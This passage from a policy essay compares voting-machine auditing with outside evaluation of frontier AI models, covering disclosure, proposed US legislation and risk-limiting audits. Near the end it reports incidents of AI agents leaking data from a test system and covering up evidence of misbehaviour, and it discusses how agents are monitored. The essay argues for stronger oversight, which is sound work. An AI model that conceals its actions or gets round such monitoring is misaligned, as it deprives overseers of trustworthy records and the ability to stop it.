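A published flaw can help attackers as well as the people trying to fix it. Nobody has shown that anyone used an attack from the voting studies to change a real election, perhaps because most of those attacks required access to a machine or a voter's connection. By contrast, anyone with an account can try a published jailbreak immediately. Some findings about AI also remain dangerous after the developer fixes the model. Instructions for making a pathogen still work after the model that wrote them is gone, whereas a flaw in a voting machine is harmless once nobody uses the machine. Redaction on safety grounds is therefore easier to justify for AI, although it applies to only a small share of what evaluators find.

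Election officials also worry that reports of flaws will convince people that somebody stole an election. That worry is reasonable after 2020. When Georgia decided to replace Coffee County's equipment, which could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, its secretary of state said the replacement would avoid "distraction and misinformation", The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. But the false claims didn't depend on outsiders seeing the software. Bower notes that in December 2020, weeks before anyone copied the software, Trump's allies cited supposed irregularities in Coffee County in draft orders for the federal government to seize voting machines. The state then made things worse by denying a real breach.

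AI evaluators can raise false alarms too, because they often put models in unusual situations. AISI warned that it had seen only a few events under very specific conditions, and was unsure when the models recognised that they were acting in the real world. Explaining those limits seems a better answer to false alarms than keeping the results secret. The developer can also publish a reply, as organisations examined by the Swiss government may do.

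### Where the comparison breaks down

A researcher who buys a second-hand voting machine can test it for years and lend it to a sceptic who wants to repeat the test, but a developer can change or withdraw a hosted model at any time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, so auditors should state what would invalidate those conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum says that repeating a test may require a nearly identical version of the model, which can be hard to get. If a developer says it has fixed a flaw and withdraws the old version, outsiders may be unable to check the original finding. Developers could solve much of this problem by keeping every version that evaluators test and letting other approved examiners use it.

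Being able to change a model quickly is also an advantage, because a developer can repair a hosted model for all its users at once, whereas Georgia put off installing Dominion's fix until after the 2024 election. Faster repair weakens one argument for long publication delays, at least for flaws that a developer knows how to fix.

Reading a voting machine's code can also reveal much more than reading a model's weights. The Swiss reviewers could point to the code that let a server obtain a secret number and explain how someone could use that number to cheat. No single weight determines when a model deceives people, and researchers can interpret only some of what the weights do together. An examiner may find signs of deception in a model's internals, but finding none doesn't show that the model is honest.

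So access to a model's weights is less useful by itself than access to a voting system's source code, and records of what the model did matter more.

### Who can say no to a developer?

When California withdrew approval from a voting machine, its counties had to meet new conditions or stop using it. Few bodies have that kind of power over frontier models. A developer has so many customers that losing one, even a government, may make little difference to its plans. The European Commission is a partial exception. Under the EU's AI Act, it can ask a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market, and can fine the developer for refusing.

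Members of the US Congress have proposed similar powers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require independent audits and reports of serious incidents, and its national standards were meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules. In September, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, called for a law that would put independent monitors inside all AI companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

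By early December there were three main proposals, which Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Schiff | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
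| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for some unintended harm their models cause |

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would also leave stronger state laws in place. None has become law, and any that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

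The MONITOR Act is the closest to voting-machine certification and could have the same problem, because a regulator with weak tests could approve dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act deals more directly with access, because the evaluators inside a company would answer to the government and the company couldn't simply stop inviting them. The revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block a model without setting binding standards for developers, so its decisions might be harder to defend in court.

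### How paper ballots reduced the need for access

Even a government with full access to a voting machine can't be sure that it has found every flaw. In 2006 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and John Wack of the US standards agency NIST proposed a requirement that doesn't depend on finding them all. They called a voting system software-independent if an undetected error in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the election result. The software may still have errors, but people must be able to tell when one has changed the result.

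If malicious code changed the votes on Diebold's paperless touchscreens, officials had only the machines' own altered records to check. A paper ballot that the voter has marked or checked gives officials a separate record. Cryptographic proofs can provide a similar check for internet voting, but only if they are sound, and Switzerland's proofs in 2019 were unsound.

In a risk-limiting audit, officials check a random sample of paper ballots and keep going until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. Suppose 100,000 people voted, and Ann beat Bob 60% to 40% in the machine count. Officials set a risk limit of 10%, so if Ann didn't actually win, the audit has at most a 10% chance of accepting the result. They start with a score of 1 and draw ballots at random.

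1. For every ballot for Ann, they multiply the score by 1.2. That is her reported share, 0.6, divided by the 0.5 she would have in a tie.
2. For every ballot for Bob, they multiply the score by 0.8, which is 0.4 divided by 0.5.
3. If the score reaches 10, they stop and accept the result.
4. If the score stays too low, they keep drawing and may end up counting every ballot by hand. A full hand count then decides the winner.

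If the machines were right, a typical sample of 120 ballots would have 72 for Ann and 48 for Bob. The score would be 1.2⁷² × 0.8⁴⁸, or about 11.2, so the officials could stop.

If the race was really a tie, each ballot would be equally likely to raise the score by a fifth or lower it by a fifth. This is like repeatedly betting a fifth of your money on a fair coin toss. The chance of ever turning $1 into $10 this way is at most one in ten, which is where the risk limit comes from. If Bob really won, the chance is even smaller.

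Officials have to check more ballots when a race is close. If Ann had reportedly won by 52% to 48%, they would need to check about 2,900 on average. But they wouldn't need the source code or the vendor's permission for either audit.

In 2017 Colorado became the first US state to run these audits statewide. When copies of Mesa County's server leaked four years later, officials could still compare the machines' results with the paper ballots. Georgia counted about five million paper ballots by hand after the 2020 presidential election and confirmed that Joe Biden had won. The hand count didn't end the argument. The prosecutor who dropped the Georgia case wrote that many people "may never be convinced otherwise", Georgia Recorder reported.

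Audits have technical limits too. They work only if officials keep the ballots safe and know how many there are, and if the paper shows what voters wanted. In the Georgia attacks, a hand count of the printed text would reveal changes made only to the QR codes. But if a touchscreen changed both the text and the code, auditors could miss it unless voters noticed, and many people don't check their printouts carefully.

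Researchers need access even where audits work well. An audit can show that the machines named the wrong winner, but it won't explain why or reveal a flaw that lets someone find out how people voted. With paper ballots, the public doesn't have to wait for those researchers before trusting a result.

### Does AI have an equivalent?

AI has an equivalent for some tasks. If a model writes a mathematical proof that a separate program can check, people can trust the proof without knowing how the model works. Programmers can similarly test some of the code that a model writes, although tests can miss flaws.

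Most of what worries evaluators can't be checked against a right answer the way a vote count can be checked against the ballots. This includes how an AI agent behaves during a week of work on a company's computers. The closest equivalent to the ballots is probably a complete record of what the agent did, kept where the agent can't change it. AISI caught its July incident this way, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, so it didn't have to rely on the models' own account. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect these record-keeping tools as critical security systems.

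Random sampling would also work less well than it does in an election. Checking 120 ballots can be enough to confirm a 60% win, because thousands of votes would have to be wrong for the reported winner to have lost. But a single action by an AI agent might do serious damage. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts and found no serious misbehaviour, they could be about 95% confident that it occurred in fewer than one transcript in a thousand. A million tasks could still include hundreds with serious misbehaviour.

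A good record also can't undo the harm an AI agent causes. Election officials who discover a miscount can recount the paper ballots and declare the right winner, but a developer can't reverse its agent's attack on another company. The people monitoring an agent therefore need to be able to stop it while it is working, and someone needs the power to prevent an unsafe model from being used at all.

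Developers also keep the records themselves. In an election, members of the public can often watch officials draw and read the ballots, but outsiders can't see an AI company's monitoring data unless the company or a law allows it. The vulnerabilities found at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 were in the monitoring systems that would produce much of this data, so outsiders also need enough access to test whether it is reliable. The public therefore loses more when access is restricted in AI than in an election with well-audited paper ballots.
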